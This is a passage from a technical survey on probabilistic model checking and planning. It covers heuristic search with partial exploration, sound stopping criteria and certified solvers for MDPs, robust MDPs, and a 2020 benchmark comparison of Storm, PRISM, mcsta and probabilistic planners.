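This approach is well suited to problems with constraints, because a linear program can include a cap directly and return a randomised policy. LRTDP keeps one value per state and picks a single best action, so it can't directly represent such a policy. Maximising goal probability without constraints doesn't require randomisation, though, and i-dual has to solve a new linear program each time it extends the explored part of the MDP. That is usually slower than repeated updates, although i-dual can still save work if it leaves most of the MDP unexplored.

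### Partial exploration in model checking

In 2014 Tomáš Brázdil and colleagues brought bounded real-time dynamic programming, an algorithm related to LRTDP, into probabilistic model checking. The algorithm keeps a lower and an upper bound for each state, and its trials concentrate on states whose bounds are far apart. When choosing a successor, it weights each one by its probability times the gap between its bounds. For example, a successor with probability 0.5 and bounds of 0.90 and 0.91 has a weight of 0.005, while one with probability 0.1 and bounds of 0 and 1 has a weight of 0.1. The algorithm therefore chooses the less likely successor 20 times as often. It can stop when the initial state's bounds are close enough.

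Brázdil and colleagues had to extend the algorithm because end components can keep an upper bound at 1, as traps do in LRTDP. Their extension also merges these components during the search. Klauck and colleagues describe the first experiments as preliminary but promising.

Two bounds are particularly useful for the threshold questions that model checkers often answer. A search to decide whether the robot succeeds with probability at least 0.9 can stop as soon as the lower bound reaches 0.9 or the upper bound drops below it. Steinmetz and colleagues tested early stopping in planning and found that it increased the number of solved problems by 8% for a threshold of 0.2 and by 7% for 0.9. They also tried choosing each successor by the gap between its bounds, but for LRTDP this worked no better than drawing successors by probability alone.

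Later verification tools extended the idea. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes PET, a model checker built around value iteration with partial exploration. PET started from Brázdil's method for reachability and now also handles long-run average rewards. It can also compute cores, which are sets of states that the system is very unlikely to leave under any policy. A tool can then analyse only the core, with a small, known loss of accuracy.

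Partial exploration can also make infinite models tractable. STAMINA, for example, works on models of chemical reactions in which the number of molecules has no upper limit. It repeatedly extends a finite part of the state space and passes it to PRISM or Storm for numerical analysis. STAMINA only has to find the states that matter to the probability, not a best policy, because these models run in continuous time and involve no choices.

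Klauck and colleagues brought the planning algorithms into verification more directly by implementing a preliminary version of heuristic search with FRET in the Modest Toolset. Dead-end tests such as $h^{\max}$ work on a planner's facts and actions, so they are hard to apply to JANI models with arithmetic. Even without such tests, FRET-π with LRTDP solved 96 of the planning problems with cycles, 15 more than value iteration, although nearly all its bounds started at 1.

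## How far a reported probability can be trusted

Value iteration and heuristic search usually stop when their values have almost stopped changing. A slowly changing value can still be far from correct, so a tool may report a probability to six decimal places when even the first is wrong.

### How the usual stopping rule fails

Ordinary value iteration stops when a round changes no state's value by more than a threshold, often 0.000001. Suppose that at each step a machine fails with probability 0.0000005, reaches its goal with probability 0.0000005, and otherwise stays in the same state. It is certain to fail or finish eventually, and the two are equally likely, so its failure probability is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0, and its first update gives

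$$
0.0000005\times 1+0.0000005\times 0+0.999999\times 0=0.0000005.
$$

The value has changed by less than the threshold, so the tool stops and reports a failure probability of 0.0000005, when the true probability is 0.5. The tool would therefore select this machine over one that fails with probability 0.1.

A smaller threshold reduces the error but doesn't bound it. After $k$ updates the value is $0.5\,(1-0.999999^k)$, and the remaining error is about a million times the latest change. With a threshold of $10^{-9}$, the tool stops after 6.2 million updates at 0.499, still 0.001 too low. Some tools divide the change by the current value before comparing it with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.000001, such a tool stops after about 690,000 updates and reports 0.25 instead of 0.5. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler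 and colleagues, 2025) notes that the result can be arbitrarily wrong under either rule.

A tool could solve this model by removing the loop and dividing 0.0000005 by 0.000001, the probability of leaving the state. Long cycles through many states cause the same slow convergence and are harder to remove. Češka and colleagues count cycles back to the initial state among the most difficult cases for value iteration.

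### Which errors make a system look safer

The direction of the error depends on the starting value and on what the tool computes.

| Quantity | Starting value | Error after stopping early | How the system looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 0 | too low | safer than it is |
| Failure probability | 1 | too high | riskier than it is |
| Goal probability | 0 | too low | riskier than it is |
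| Goal probability | 1 | too high | safer than it is |

Model checkers traditionally start from 0, so they understate both probabilities, which is cautious for the goal but dangerous for failure. Because every run of the machine ends in failure or at the goal, a tool could instead compute the goal probability from 0 and subtract it from 1. After one update, this gives a failure probability of 0.9999995, which is just as inaccurate but cautious.

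Planners that start from an optimistic bound overestimate the probability of reaching the goal. If LRTDP gives the machine's state an initial value of 1 and uses a tolerance of 0.000001, it can label the state solved after one update and report a goal probability of 0.9999995.

Volk and colleagues show a milder case in Storm, using the fruit-picking game. With the default precision of $10^{-6}$, the players' best chance of winning is 0.6314. With a precision of 0.1, Storm reports 0.5815, which is too low but within the requested precision.

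A tool needs an upper bound on the failure probability to prove that a system is safe, because a lower bound can only prove that it is unsafe. *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe, 2026) uses both bounds for systems that can fail in several ways, such as a robot that may collide, fall or lose communication. The paper's algorithm repeatedly uses Storm to compute bounds on a weighted sum of the failure probabilities. It declares the system safe only when every combination of probabilities allowed by the upper bounds is acceptable. If those bounds were too low, the algorithm could approve an unsafe system.

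### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration, which Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege described in 2014, computes a lower and an upper bound for every state. The lower bounds start at 0 and the upper bounds at 1, except where the answer is already known. The tool updates both with the Bellman equation and stops when they are close enough.

For the machine, one update gives bounds of 0.0000005 and 0.9999995 on the failure probability. These bounds provide almost no information about its value, but the gap between them shows that the tool has to continue. After about 13.8 million updates, the bounds are less than 0.000001 apart, and the true value, 0.5, must lie between them.

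The upper bounds work only if the tool first handles end components, which can keep the bounds at 1, as traps do in LRTDP. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives an example in which two states each keep the other's upper bound at 1.

The remedy is to collapse each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that leave it. FRET can do the same with the traps it finds, but interval iteration needs all end components collapsed before it starts. If the tool is minimising the probability of reaching the goal, it can instead give the value 0 to every state in an end component with no goal state, since a policy can keep the system there forever.

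Once the tool has collapsed the end components, every policy must eventually finish, so the bounds are guaranteed to meet. The guaranteed rate can be very slow, however. Let $\eta$ be the smallest transition probability, and suppose that under any policy the run has some chance of ending within $I$ steps. Then every $I$ updates multiply the gap between the bounds by at most $1-\eta^I$. With $\eta=0.1$ and $I=10$, about 1.4 trillion updates are enough to reduce the gap to 0.000001. Kohlen and colleagues report that the bounds converge much faster than this on most models.

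Expected costs need another step because, unlike probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, they have no natural upper limit. In *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017), Christel Baier, Joachim Klein and colleagues extended interval iteration to expected rewards, for which the tool must first compute an upper bound to start from.

### Faster ways to find an upper bound

*Sound Value Iteration* (2018), by Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen, avoids the need for a starting upper bound. For each state $s$, the algorithm computes $x_k(s)$, the probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps, and $y_k(s)$, the probability that the outcome is still undecided after $k$ steps. If every undecided state has a value between $\ell$ and $u$, then

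$$
x_k(s)+y_k(s)\,\ell\ \le\ \text{value of } s\ \le\ x_k(s)+y_k(s)\,u.
$$

In the best case, a run that starts in the undecided state with the highest value is back in that state if it is still undecided after $k$ steps. The state's value $u$ would then satisfy $u=x_k+y_k\,u$, so the algorithm can use the largest $x_k/(1-y_k)$ among the undecided states as the upper bound $u$ and the smallest as the lower bound $\ell$. For the machine, $x_1=0.0000005$ and $y_1=0.999999$, so both bounds are 0.5 after a single update.

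This calculation assumes a fixed policy. In an MDP, the best action can change with $u$, so the algorithm also tracks how far it can lower $u$ before its chosen actions might stop being optimal.

Optimistic value iteration tests a guessed upper bound. The guess is valid if one update raises no state's value above it. For the machine, a guess of 0.6 passes because the update lowers it to 0.5999999, while a guess of 0.4 fails because the update raises it to 0.4000001.

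The algorithm first runs ordinary value iteration until it meets the usual stopping rule, then adds a small margin to the values and tests the result. For the machine, it might test 0.0000015. The update raises this to about 0.000002, so the algorithm rejects the guess and continues with a stricter threshold.

*Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses similar tests to narrow the range for a state. When a test shows that a guess is too high or too low, the algorithm can discard the part of the range on the wrong side. If each test halves the range, 20 tests reduce it from 1 to less than 0.000001. In larger models, some tests are inconclusive, and the algorithm needs more updates before it can decide.

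Exact arithmetic avoids approximation. Policy iteration with fractions returns exactly $1/2$ for the machine. In large models, though, the numerators and denominators can become so long that every calculation is slow.

Guaranteed bounds add moderate overhead in tests. The revised practitioner's guide reports that interval iteration and optimistic value iteration in Storm each solved slightly more problems than ordinary value iteration under the same time limit. Hartmanns and colleagues recommend value iteration, including the optimistic version, as a sensible default. QComp 2020 distinguished tools by the kind of precision they guaranteed.

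Sound stopping rules for more general models are less developed. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (2025) presents the first such rule for games in which players choose actions simultaneously, but leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

### Rounding errors

These guarantees assume exact calculations, but most tools use floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. Adding 0.1 ten times in this format gives 0.9999999999999999, so a tool could report a failure probability slightly below 1 for a model whose ten equally likely outcomes are all failures. Such errors are tiny, but when a probability is very close to its limit, they can make a tool report the wrong result about whether the limit is met.

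A tool can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. It then doesn't need to estimate the rounding error in advance, because the final gap between the bounds includes it. However, this rounding can slow convergence or prevent the bounds from meeting.

### Certificates and verified solvers

A correct algorithm can still have a faulty implementation. Kohlen and colleagues found that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration leaves out a detail that matters on only one of the 78 models in the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set. They also report that mcsta's interval iteration for expected rewards fails to converge on some inputs.

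One solution is to have the tool produce a certificate that a simpler program can check. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) develops such certificates. For an upper bound, the certificate is a list of values, and the checker confirms that one update raises none of them.

A lower bound requires more evidence than an upper bound because a robot can loop forever without reaching the goal. If a tool claims a lower bound of 0.99 for the three-state robot, whose maximum goal probability is 0.98, an update doesn't lower the value, because the robot can wait and keep it at 0.99. The certificate must therefore also list a finite distance to the goal for every state with a positive value, using only actions that preserve the claimed values. Waiting is the only action that preserves 0.99, and it never brings the robot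 closer to the goal, so the checker rejects the claim. A claim of 0.98 passes because the long route preserves it and can lead directly to the goal.

Chatterjee and colleagues added certificates to Storm and proved their checker correct in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing proofs that a small trusted core verifies. They tested exact policy iteration and several versions of interval iteration, with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory. Standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding errors. Rounding in the safe direction helped, and so did smoothing. Smoothing mixes each new value with the old one, which makes rounding errors less likely to reverse the direction of change.

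Exact policy iteration and the best version of interval iteration together solved and certified 396 of 447 instances. Producing a certificate usually took up to twice as long as solving the model alone when using policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long when using interval iteration. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, but certificate generation usually timed out on models with more than 10 million. Checking the certificates also helped the team find bugs in Storm.

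Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the solver itself. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that interval iteration computes valid bounds, and extended the proof to low-level floating-point code that rounds in the safe direction. They then built this code into mcsta and tested it on 49 instances with 1 million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as mcsta's unverified versions but used about 20% more memory than the standard one. The proof doesn't guarantee that the floating-point bounds will meet, but on all 49 instances they came within $10^{-6}$ of each other.

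A verified solver can handle larger models, while certificates let developers change the solver without proving it correct again. Neither method yet covers the whole process. Chatterjee and colleagues don't verify the step that turns a PRISM or JANI file into an MDP. Kohlen and colleagues also rely on unverified code in mcsta to build the MDP and collapse its end components. A mistake in these steps could produce a result that is proven correct for an MDP that doesn't match the original model.

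### What planners guarantee

LRTDP with FRET, as in the extended mGPT, normally keeps only an upper bound on the goal probability. That bound is valid apart from rounding errors, but the policy may have a much lower probability of reaching the goal. For the machine, 0.9999995 is a correct upper bound on a goal probability of 0.5. The planner also needs a lower bound to find out what a policy achieves.

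Some planning algorithms bound the error in the probability they report. Bounded real-time dynamic programming keeps a lower and an upper bound, and Steinmetz and colleagues also tested searches with two bounds for MaxProb. Once the search has removed the relevant traps, the two bounds give the same kind of guarantee as interval iteration, but only for the states that matter to the initial state's value. I-dual depends on the accuracy of its linear programming solver, which isn't guaranteed, as Gurobi's wrong results on the runtime-monitoring models showed.

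Checkable certificates aren't yet available for searches that explore only some of the states. Chatterjee and colleagues describe certificates that assign a value to every state, and leave partial exploration to future work.

### When the model is wrong

Even a verified result describes only the model. Suppose a robot crashed in 10 of 100 test runs on the short route, so the modeller set the crash probability to 0.1. A standard 95% confidence interval for that probability runs from about 0.06 to 0.17. A model checker can use the 0.1 to compute results to six decimal places, but the test data don't determine the crash probability even to two.

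Small errors in the model can also cause large errors in the reported probability. If the modeller sets the machine's failure probability per step to 0.0000005 when it is actually 0.000001, the overall failure probability comes out as 0.5 instead of about 0.67.

Robust MDPs address part of this problem by replacing the exact probabilities for each action with a set of possible probability distributions. Interval MDPs are the special case in which a range for each transition probability defines this set. To obtain a cautious result, the tool assumes the least favourable distribution in the set. Let $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ be the set of permitted probability distributions for action $a$ in state $s$. For states whose value isn't already known, the Bellman equation for the maximum goal probability becomes

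$$
x_s=\max_{a\in A(s)}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{t\in S}p(t)\,x_t.
$$

For the fruit-picking game, Volk and colleagues replaced the probability of $1/6$ for each side of the die with a range from $5/36$ to $7/36$. The six probabilities still have to add up to 1, so in the worst case the three least favourable outcomes get $7/36$ each and the other three get $5/36$ each.

| Die | Best chance of winning |
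|---|---|
| Exactly fair | 0.6314 |
| Least favourable within the ranges | 0.4315 |
| Most favourable within the ranges | 0.7961 |

A change of at most $1/36$ in each probability can therefore lower the players' chance of winning by 20 percentage points. Volk and colleagues note that the players' strategy affects this chance much less. If the true probabilities lie within the ranges, the players can win with probability at least 0.4315.

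This result may be too pessimistic, because the worst case can use a differently weighted die in each state of the game, whereas a real die has the same bias throughout. Parametric models can express this by using one unknown number in many transitions, but the formula for the winning probability soon becomes too large to manage. Volk and colleagues found that it was already very large for the small version of the game, which has 90 states. Storm can instead check whether a requirement holds for all values of the unknown number within a given range, without computing the formula.

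The guarantee also depends on the ranges being correct. If a modeller estimates 1,000 probabilities and gives each a 95% confidence interval, on average 50 of the intervals will miss the true value. Wider intervals reduce this risk but make the result more pessimistic. They can't account for events that the modeller left out, such as a fall down a staircase that isn't in the model.

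## The 2020 experiment on shared benchmarks

Model checkers and planners differ in their languages, storage and algorithms, so comparing finished tools can't easily show which difference matters. In 2020, Klauck and colleagues published an experiment detailed enough to separate some of these effects. They ran three model checkers and two planners on the same 419 problems. Storm's decision-diagram engine solved 82% of the problems from verification but only 34% of those from planning. The best planner solved 45% of the verification problems and 73% of the planning problems.

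### Models, tools and limits

The verification problems were 262 instances in 12 domains from PRISM's benchmark suite. A domain is a family of related models, such as one protocol with different numbers of processes. The planning problems were 157 instances in nine domains from the planning competitions of 2004 to 2008. The researchers left a tenth planning domain, Boxworld, out of the results because no tool solved any of its 15 instances. The task was always to compute the maximum probability of reaching the goal.

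In a 2018 conference paper, Klauck and colleagues translated models only from JANI to PPDDL, so planners could run on verification models but model checkers could not run on planning models. The 2020 study added the reverse translation, so it could test planners and model checkers on each other's problems.

The model checkers were PRISM 4.4, Storm 1.3.1 and mcsta from version 3.0.108 of the Modest Toolset. The planners were Probabilistic Fast Downward and the extended mGPT, which runs I-Dual, the algorithm that solves a growing linear program. The five tools' options gave 61 configurations, 36 of them for Probabilistic Fast Downward. The research team included developers from both fields. Marcel Steinmetz and Jörg Hoffmann had worked on Probabilistic Fast Downward, and Holger Hermanns on the Modest Toolset.

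Each run had a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. All the tools used the usual stopping rule, with a threshold of 0.000001. Some planner configurations use random numbers, so each one ran five times on every instance. An instance counted as solved if at least three of the five runs succeeded.

### What the tools solved

The table gives the coverage of the basic configurations. Value iteration ran without any preprocessing, and heuristic search started with an upper bound of 1 for every state except the obvious failures. Explicit engines list states and transitions individually, symbolic engines store them as decision diagrams, and mixed engines combine the two.

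| Tool and method | Verification (262) | Planning (157) | Total (419) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm, symbolic | 215 | 54 | 269 |
| Storm, mixed | 213 | 53 | 266 |
| Storm, explicit | 164 | 71 | 235 |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward, FRET-π | 119 | 115 | 234 |
| PRISM, symbolic | 179 | 43 | 222 |
| mcsta, explicit | 145 | 65 | 210 |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward, topological value iteration | 122 | 73 | 195 |
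| PRISM, explicit | 131 | 57 | 188 |
| PRISM, FRET-π (experimental) | 121 | 58 | 179 |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward, FRET-V | 105 | 71 | 176 |
| Probabilistic Fast Downward, I-Dual | 98 | 70 | 168 |
| mGPT, I-Dual | 76 | 70 | 146 |

Storm's symbolic engine has the highest total partly because the benchmarks include more verification problems than planning problems, so the total is a poor guide to which tool is better overall.

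Tools from a domain's own field didn't always outperform those from the other field. In DiningPhilosophers, a model-checking domain where neighbours at a round table compete for forks, the planner mGPT solved all 12 instances and Storm's symbolic engine solved nine. Storm's explicit engine and the planner Probabilistic Fast Downward both solved all 15 instances of two planning domains, Drive and Elevators.

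### How much depends on single domains

In the TriangleTireworld domain, a car crosses a triangular road network where it can get a flat tyre, and only some locations have a spare. This domain has a large effect on the planning totals because it has 40 instances, while every other planning domain in the results has 12 or 15. The number is higher because the researchers added instances larger than those in the competition.

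| Planning domain | Instances | Storm, symbolic | Storm, explicit | Planner, value iteration | Planner, FRET-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 15 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Drive | 15 | 8 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Elevators | 15 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| ExplodingBlocksworld | 15 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Random | 15 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| RectangleTireworld | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Tireworld | 15 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
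| TriangleTireworld | 40 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Zenotravel | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

(In this table and the next, "planner" means Probabilistic Fast Downward.)

Without TriangleTireworld, 117 instances remain. FRET-π solves 75 of them, value iteration in the same planner solves 68, and Storm's explicit engine solves 66. Excluding the domain reduces FRET-π's lead over value iteration from 42 instances to seven, and five of those seven come from Random, a domain of randomly generated problems.

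The verification totals are uneven too. Storm's symbolic engine solved 51 more instances than its explicit engine, and two domains account for 39 of them. CouponCollector, the largest domain in the experiment, accounts for 21, and PinCracking for 18.

| Verification domain | Instances | Storm, symbolic | Storm, explicit | Planner, value iteration | Planner, FRET-π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 18 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
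| ContractSigning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| CouponCollector | 54 | 42 | 21 | 22 | 18 |
| Dice | 28 | 18 | 28 | 9 | 9 |
| DiningCryptographers | 16 | 16 | 8 | 9 | 15 |
| DiningPhilosophers | 12 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| FairExchange | 17 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Firewire | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
| IsraeliJalfon | 24 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 20 |
| MutualPnueliZuck | 17 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| PinCracking | 26 | 26 | 8 | 9 | 8 |
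| Rabin | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging the share of instances solved in each domain reduces the influence of large domains. By this measure, Storm's symbolic engine scores 82% on verification and 39% on planning, while FRET-π scores 41% and 69%. Each tool therefore leads on its own field's benchmarks regardless of how many instances each domain has, although the size of FRET-π's lead does depend on those numbers.

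### Separating storage, input and search

Some pairs of configurations differ mainly in one respect. Storm's symbolic and explicit engines store the model differently. Storm's explicit engine and the planner's value iteration both use topological value iteration but read different input languages. The planner's value iteration and FRET-π use the same tool and input language but explore the state space differently.

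| Change | Verification | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| From explicit to symbolic storage, in Storm | +51 | −17 |
| From Storm to the planner, both with topological value iteration | −42 | +2 |
| From value iteration to FRET-π, in the planner | −3 | +42 |

In all three comparisons, the effect depended on the type of model. Symbolic storage helped on verification models and hurt on planning models. The planner solved many fewer instances than Storm, but only on verification models. Selective search helped a great deal on planning models and made almost no net difference on verification models. The comparison between Storm and the planner isolates its effect less well than the other two, because the tools also differ in programming details.

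### Why decision diagrams suited one set

Many of the verification models consist of identical parts that interact little, which keeps decision diagrams small. In DiningCryptographers and DiningPhilosophers, each participant is a separate automaton with the same variables and behaviour, and larger instances only add more participants. MutualPnueliZuck and Rabin, two mutual exclusion protocols, follow the same pattern. Storm's symbolic engine solved all 16 DiningCryptographers instances, twice as many as the explicit engine.

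Klauck and colleagues write that, for historical reasons, researchers chose and designed PRISM's benchmarks to work well with symbolic engines. The engines' success on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about how often such regularity occurs in models from elsewhere.

Dice comes from the same suite, but each instance is a single automaton that encodes a complicated decision tree. Storm solved 28 instances with its explicit engine and only 18 with its symbolic engine. In Consensus, decision diagrams did save memory, but arithmetic on them was so slow that the symbolic engine took longer. Storm's mixed engine cut the running time on Consensus by more than a factor of ten and solved 15 instances, the most of any configuration in the main results. But it needs more memory than the symbolic engine, and it solved six fewer instances of PinCracking, where the number of states grows exponentially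 with instance size.

Results can also vary widely between two symbolic engines. On FairExchange, PRISM's engine solved all 17 instances, while Storm's solved nine because it didn't find a compact diagram.

Most planning models lack this regularity. In Blocksworld, moving one block can affect every other block, so the model has no separate parts to exploit in a diagram. The Random domain is built without useful structure.

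### Regrouping the tyres by hand

The tyre domains have a regular structure, in which each spare tyre behaves the same way and interacts only with the car. But the translation from PPDDL puts all the actions into one automaton, so the resulting file doesn't show which variables belong together.

The researchers therefore edited the translated TriangleTireworld files by hand. They created one automaton for the car and one for each spare tyre, and put each variable in the automaton it belonged to. Storm's symbolic engine then solved instances with triangle lengths up to 108. The largest instance in the benchmark set has length 81, and the best result in earlier publications was 74.

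Much of FRET-π's 40-to-7 lead over Storm therefore came from how the file was organised, and solving the underlying MDP didn't require a different algorithm. The result at length 108 suggests that Storm could solve all 40 instances in the edited form. That would raise its symbolic total on the planning set from 54 to 87, still below FRET-π's 115. FRET-π's own limit in this domain is unknown because it solved all 40 instances.

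The improvement also depended on people who understood the problem. PRISM and Storm can both search for a good variable order automatically, but the researchers saw no notable difference when they tried this.

### What arithmetic cost the planners

Storm read most models in a fraction of a second, but the planners first had to ground the translated arithmetic. In almost half of the verification domains, the planners spent more time reading and grounding the model than solving it. Reading and grounding took over 90% of the average running time for both planners in DiningCryptographers and IsraeliJalfon, and for Probabilistic Fast Downward with FRET-π in ContractSigning, Dice, FairExchange, Firewire and MutualPnueliZuck. These averages cover only instances that the planner solved in more than a second, so they leave out Rabin, which Probabilistic Fast Downward couldn't ground at all.

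Several of these cases have one of two causes. Firewire has a clock, which the translation represents as a bounded integer. The clock has more possible values in instances that cover a longer period, and grounding time grows exponentially over the instances while Storm's reading time stays constant. In IsraeliJalfon, a protocol in which a group of processes has to settle into a stable state, the goal condition refers to every process, so the PPDDL action that tests for the goal needs more parameters as the number of processes grows.

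Grounding also explains most of the 42-instance gap between the two implementations of topological value iteration. Of those instances, 36 are from ContractSigning, Dice and FairExchange, the three domains that the paper identifies as having arithmetic that is hard to ground. The two implementations performed almost equally on the planning set, where grounding was rarely a problem.

PRISM's experimental version of FRET-π reads PRISM files directly, so it gives a second estimate of the effect of grounding. It solved 28 Dice instances, compared with nine for the planner, and all eight Rabin instances, none of which the planner solved. It also did better on ContractSigning and MutualPnueliZuck. It did worse in most of the other domains, which Klauck and colleagues attribute to a less efficient implementation. Taking the better of the two versions in every domain gives 155 solved verification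 instances, 36 more than the planner alone but still 60 fewer than Storm's symbolic engine. Removing the overhead of grounding would therefore probably have narrowed the gap without closing it.

### When selective search saved work

FRET-π did best when some policy was certain to reach the goal, as in TriangleTireworld, DiningPhilosophers, IsraeliJalfon and Firewire. Such a policy attains the initial upper bound of 1, so LRTDP could stop after a single trial and FRET-π had only that policy to check. FRET-V used the same underlying search but solved only five TriangleTireworld instances, because so many actions tied for best that it explored nearly the whole state space.

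Even in the ordinary Tireworld domain, where most instances have no policy that is certain to reach the goal, the search had to lower the values of only a fraction of the states before its policy became optimal.

In other domains, the search could skip little. CouponCollector and Dice contain few choices, so there are few actions to rule out. In PinCracking, the chance of success is so small that LRTDP had to lower the value of almost every state it could reach. The planner solved eight PinCracking instances with FRET-π and nine with value iteration.

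### Slow convergence on cycles

The worst result for FRET-π was on Consensus, where it solved two of 18 instances while value iteration in the same planner solved 13. The states in this domain depend on one another through many cycles. LRTDP updates values only along the paths its trials take, so it needs very many trials before the values settle. FRET-π was also slower than value iteration on ExplodingBlocksworld and Zenotravel for this reason, although it solved at least as many instances there.

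I-Dual handled the cycles in Consensus better because a linear programming solver processes all the dependencies together. The planner's version solved six instances. In most other domains, I-Dual was often orders of magnitude slower than FRET-π, even when both explored the same number of states, because repeatedly solving linear programs took so long.

The two implementations of I-Dual also performed very differently. Probabilistic Fast Downward solved all 33 Firewire instances to mGPT's 18, but only five TriangleTireworld instances to mGPT's 15. They usually explored similar numbers of states on the problems both solved, so the differences in running time came mostly from programming details. A low score for I-Dual in the main table therefore partly reflects its implementation.

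### Heuristics and preprocessing

The main results use no dead-end detection, which could seem to put planners at a disadvantage. In a separate test, the researchers added several dead-end heuristics to Probabilistic Fast Downward. The best, $h^{\max}$, noticeably reduced the number of explored states in only four domains: Dice, PinCracking, RectangleTireworld and ExplodingBlocksworld.

Heuristics for detecting dead ends were of little use in many domains. CouponCollector, DiningCryptographers, IsraeliJalfon and Elevators have no dead ends. In FairExchange, Tireworld and TriangleTireworld, most or all of the dead ends are states where no action is available, which any planner recognises when it reaches them. A heuristic can spot such a state one step earlier, but computing the heuristic usually took more time than this saved. More elaborate heuristics were even slower because they built large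 tables before the search began or solved a linear program for every state.

With $h^{\max}$, the planner's value iteration solved ten more instances of PinCracking and one more of ExplodingBlocksworld, but one fewer of DiningCryptographers. Steinmetz and colleagues had found a much broader benefit in 2016, on benchmarks that included many tasks with limited resources.

Preprocessing made more difference to PRISM. One of its mixed engines solved 141 verification instances in the basic setting. When it first identified the states with probability 0 or 1, it solved 25 more across DiningCryptographers, DiningPhilosophers, IsraeliJalfon and Rabin. The goal probability is 1 in all four domains, so PRISM could stop before doing any numerical work. With the same option, PRISM's symbolic engine solved nine more instances in IsraeliJalfon and two more in CouponCollector. PRISM could therefore solve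 more instances than the basic results show, but still fewer than Storm.

### How far the results reach

The usual stopping rule doesn't bound the error, so a tool could score a point by stopping too early with a wrong probability. Consensus is a likely place for such errors because it converges slowly, and it is one of the domains where the methods differed most. Repeating the experiment with guaranteed error bounds could change some scores.

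The 4 GB memory limit probably favoured engines that store models compactly. PRISM's mixed engine was usually faster than its symbolic engine but solved fewer instances, largely because it ran out of memory. With more memory, explicit and mixed engines might have done as well as symbolic ones on some models.

The thirty-minute time limit is harder to judge. Hoffmann and colleagues write that planning research focuses on finding solutions quickly at run time, while model checking focuses on complete analysis at design time. Thirty minutes is too long for a robot waiting for its next action, but an engineer checking a design could allow much more.

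Translating the planning models both helped and hindered the model checkers. The recorded times include reading and grounding a model but not translating it, so the model checkers' times exclude the grounding that Probabilistic Fast Downward had already done. This advantage was small, since grounding took a noticeable share of the planner's time in only one planning domain, RectangleTireworld. But the translated files also hid the structure that symbolic engines need.

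The choice of instances also depended on Probabilistic Fast Downward. If it couldn't ground a planning problem, there was no JANI version, so the problem was excluded from the benchmark set. This excluded the three largest RectangleTireworld instances and three whole domains. Verification problems that it couldn't ground stayed in the set and counted as failures for the planner.

The experiment leaves out handshakes, expected costs, minimum probabilities and complex temporal formulas, so it covers only part of what model checkers are used for. The planning results depend heavily on one research tool. Few planners at the time guaranteed an optimal goal probability, and the original version of FRET was no longer available. The tool versions are now more than six years old, and the experiment predates the pattern databases of Klößner and colleagues.

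### Recommendations to each side

Klauck and colleagues recommend that planners directly support numeric variables and more general goals. They also suggest combining grounding with methods that keep an action's parameters, so that the planner creates fewer copies of the action. Symbolic value iteration could also be useful in planning if tools can detect the kind of structure that the researchers had to expose by hand in TriangleTireworld.

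Their main recommendation for model checkers is to adopt heuristic search. They consider this more promising than further translation, because a model checker can already read the features that are hard to express in PPDDL. The search could also use abstraction techniques from verification research, which might give better upper bounds.

The team followed its own recommendation and extended its preliminary version of FRET-π in the Modest Toolset beyond maximum probabilities. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) describes the resulting tool, Modysh, which computes maximum and minimum probabilities and expected rewards, with or without a bound such as a step limit. In Klauck's tests, Modysh was competitive with leading model checkers and outperformed them on very large state spaces. These results support the recommendation, although they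 come from the tool's developer. Klauck's list of properties for Modysh doesn't include general temporal formulas, which the 2020 paper named as a major challenge for heuristic search.

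## Tool competitions and what they measure

The International Probabilistic Planning Competition (IPPC) scores each planner on what it achieves when acting in a simulator. QComp, the verification community's comparison of quantitative tools, instead measures whether each tool computes the right number and how fast.

For the three-state robot, a planner that always takes the long route would reach the goal in about 29 of 30 simulated runs. The IPPC doesn't require the planner to report the probability of a crash. A QComp tool would have to report the maximum probability of reaching the goal as a value between 0.97902 and 0.98098, but it wouldn't have to identify the route that achieves it.

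### Scoring planners by simulated runs

*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) describes the language, domains and evaluation method of the first IPPC, held in 2004. Planners sent their actions to a simulation server one at a time, as mGPT did, and their scores depended on how often they reached the goal or how much reward they collected. One track admitted planners with hand-written advice for particular domains. Thiébaux and colleagues came second in that track and in a group of general problems, most of which the organisers had not released beforehand.

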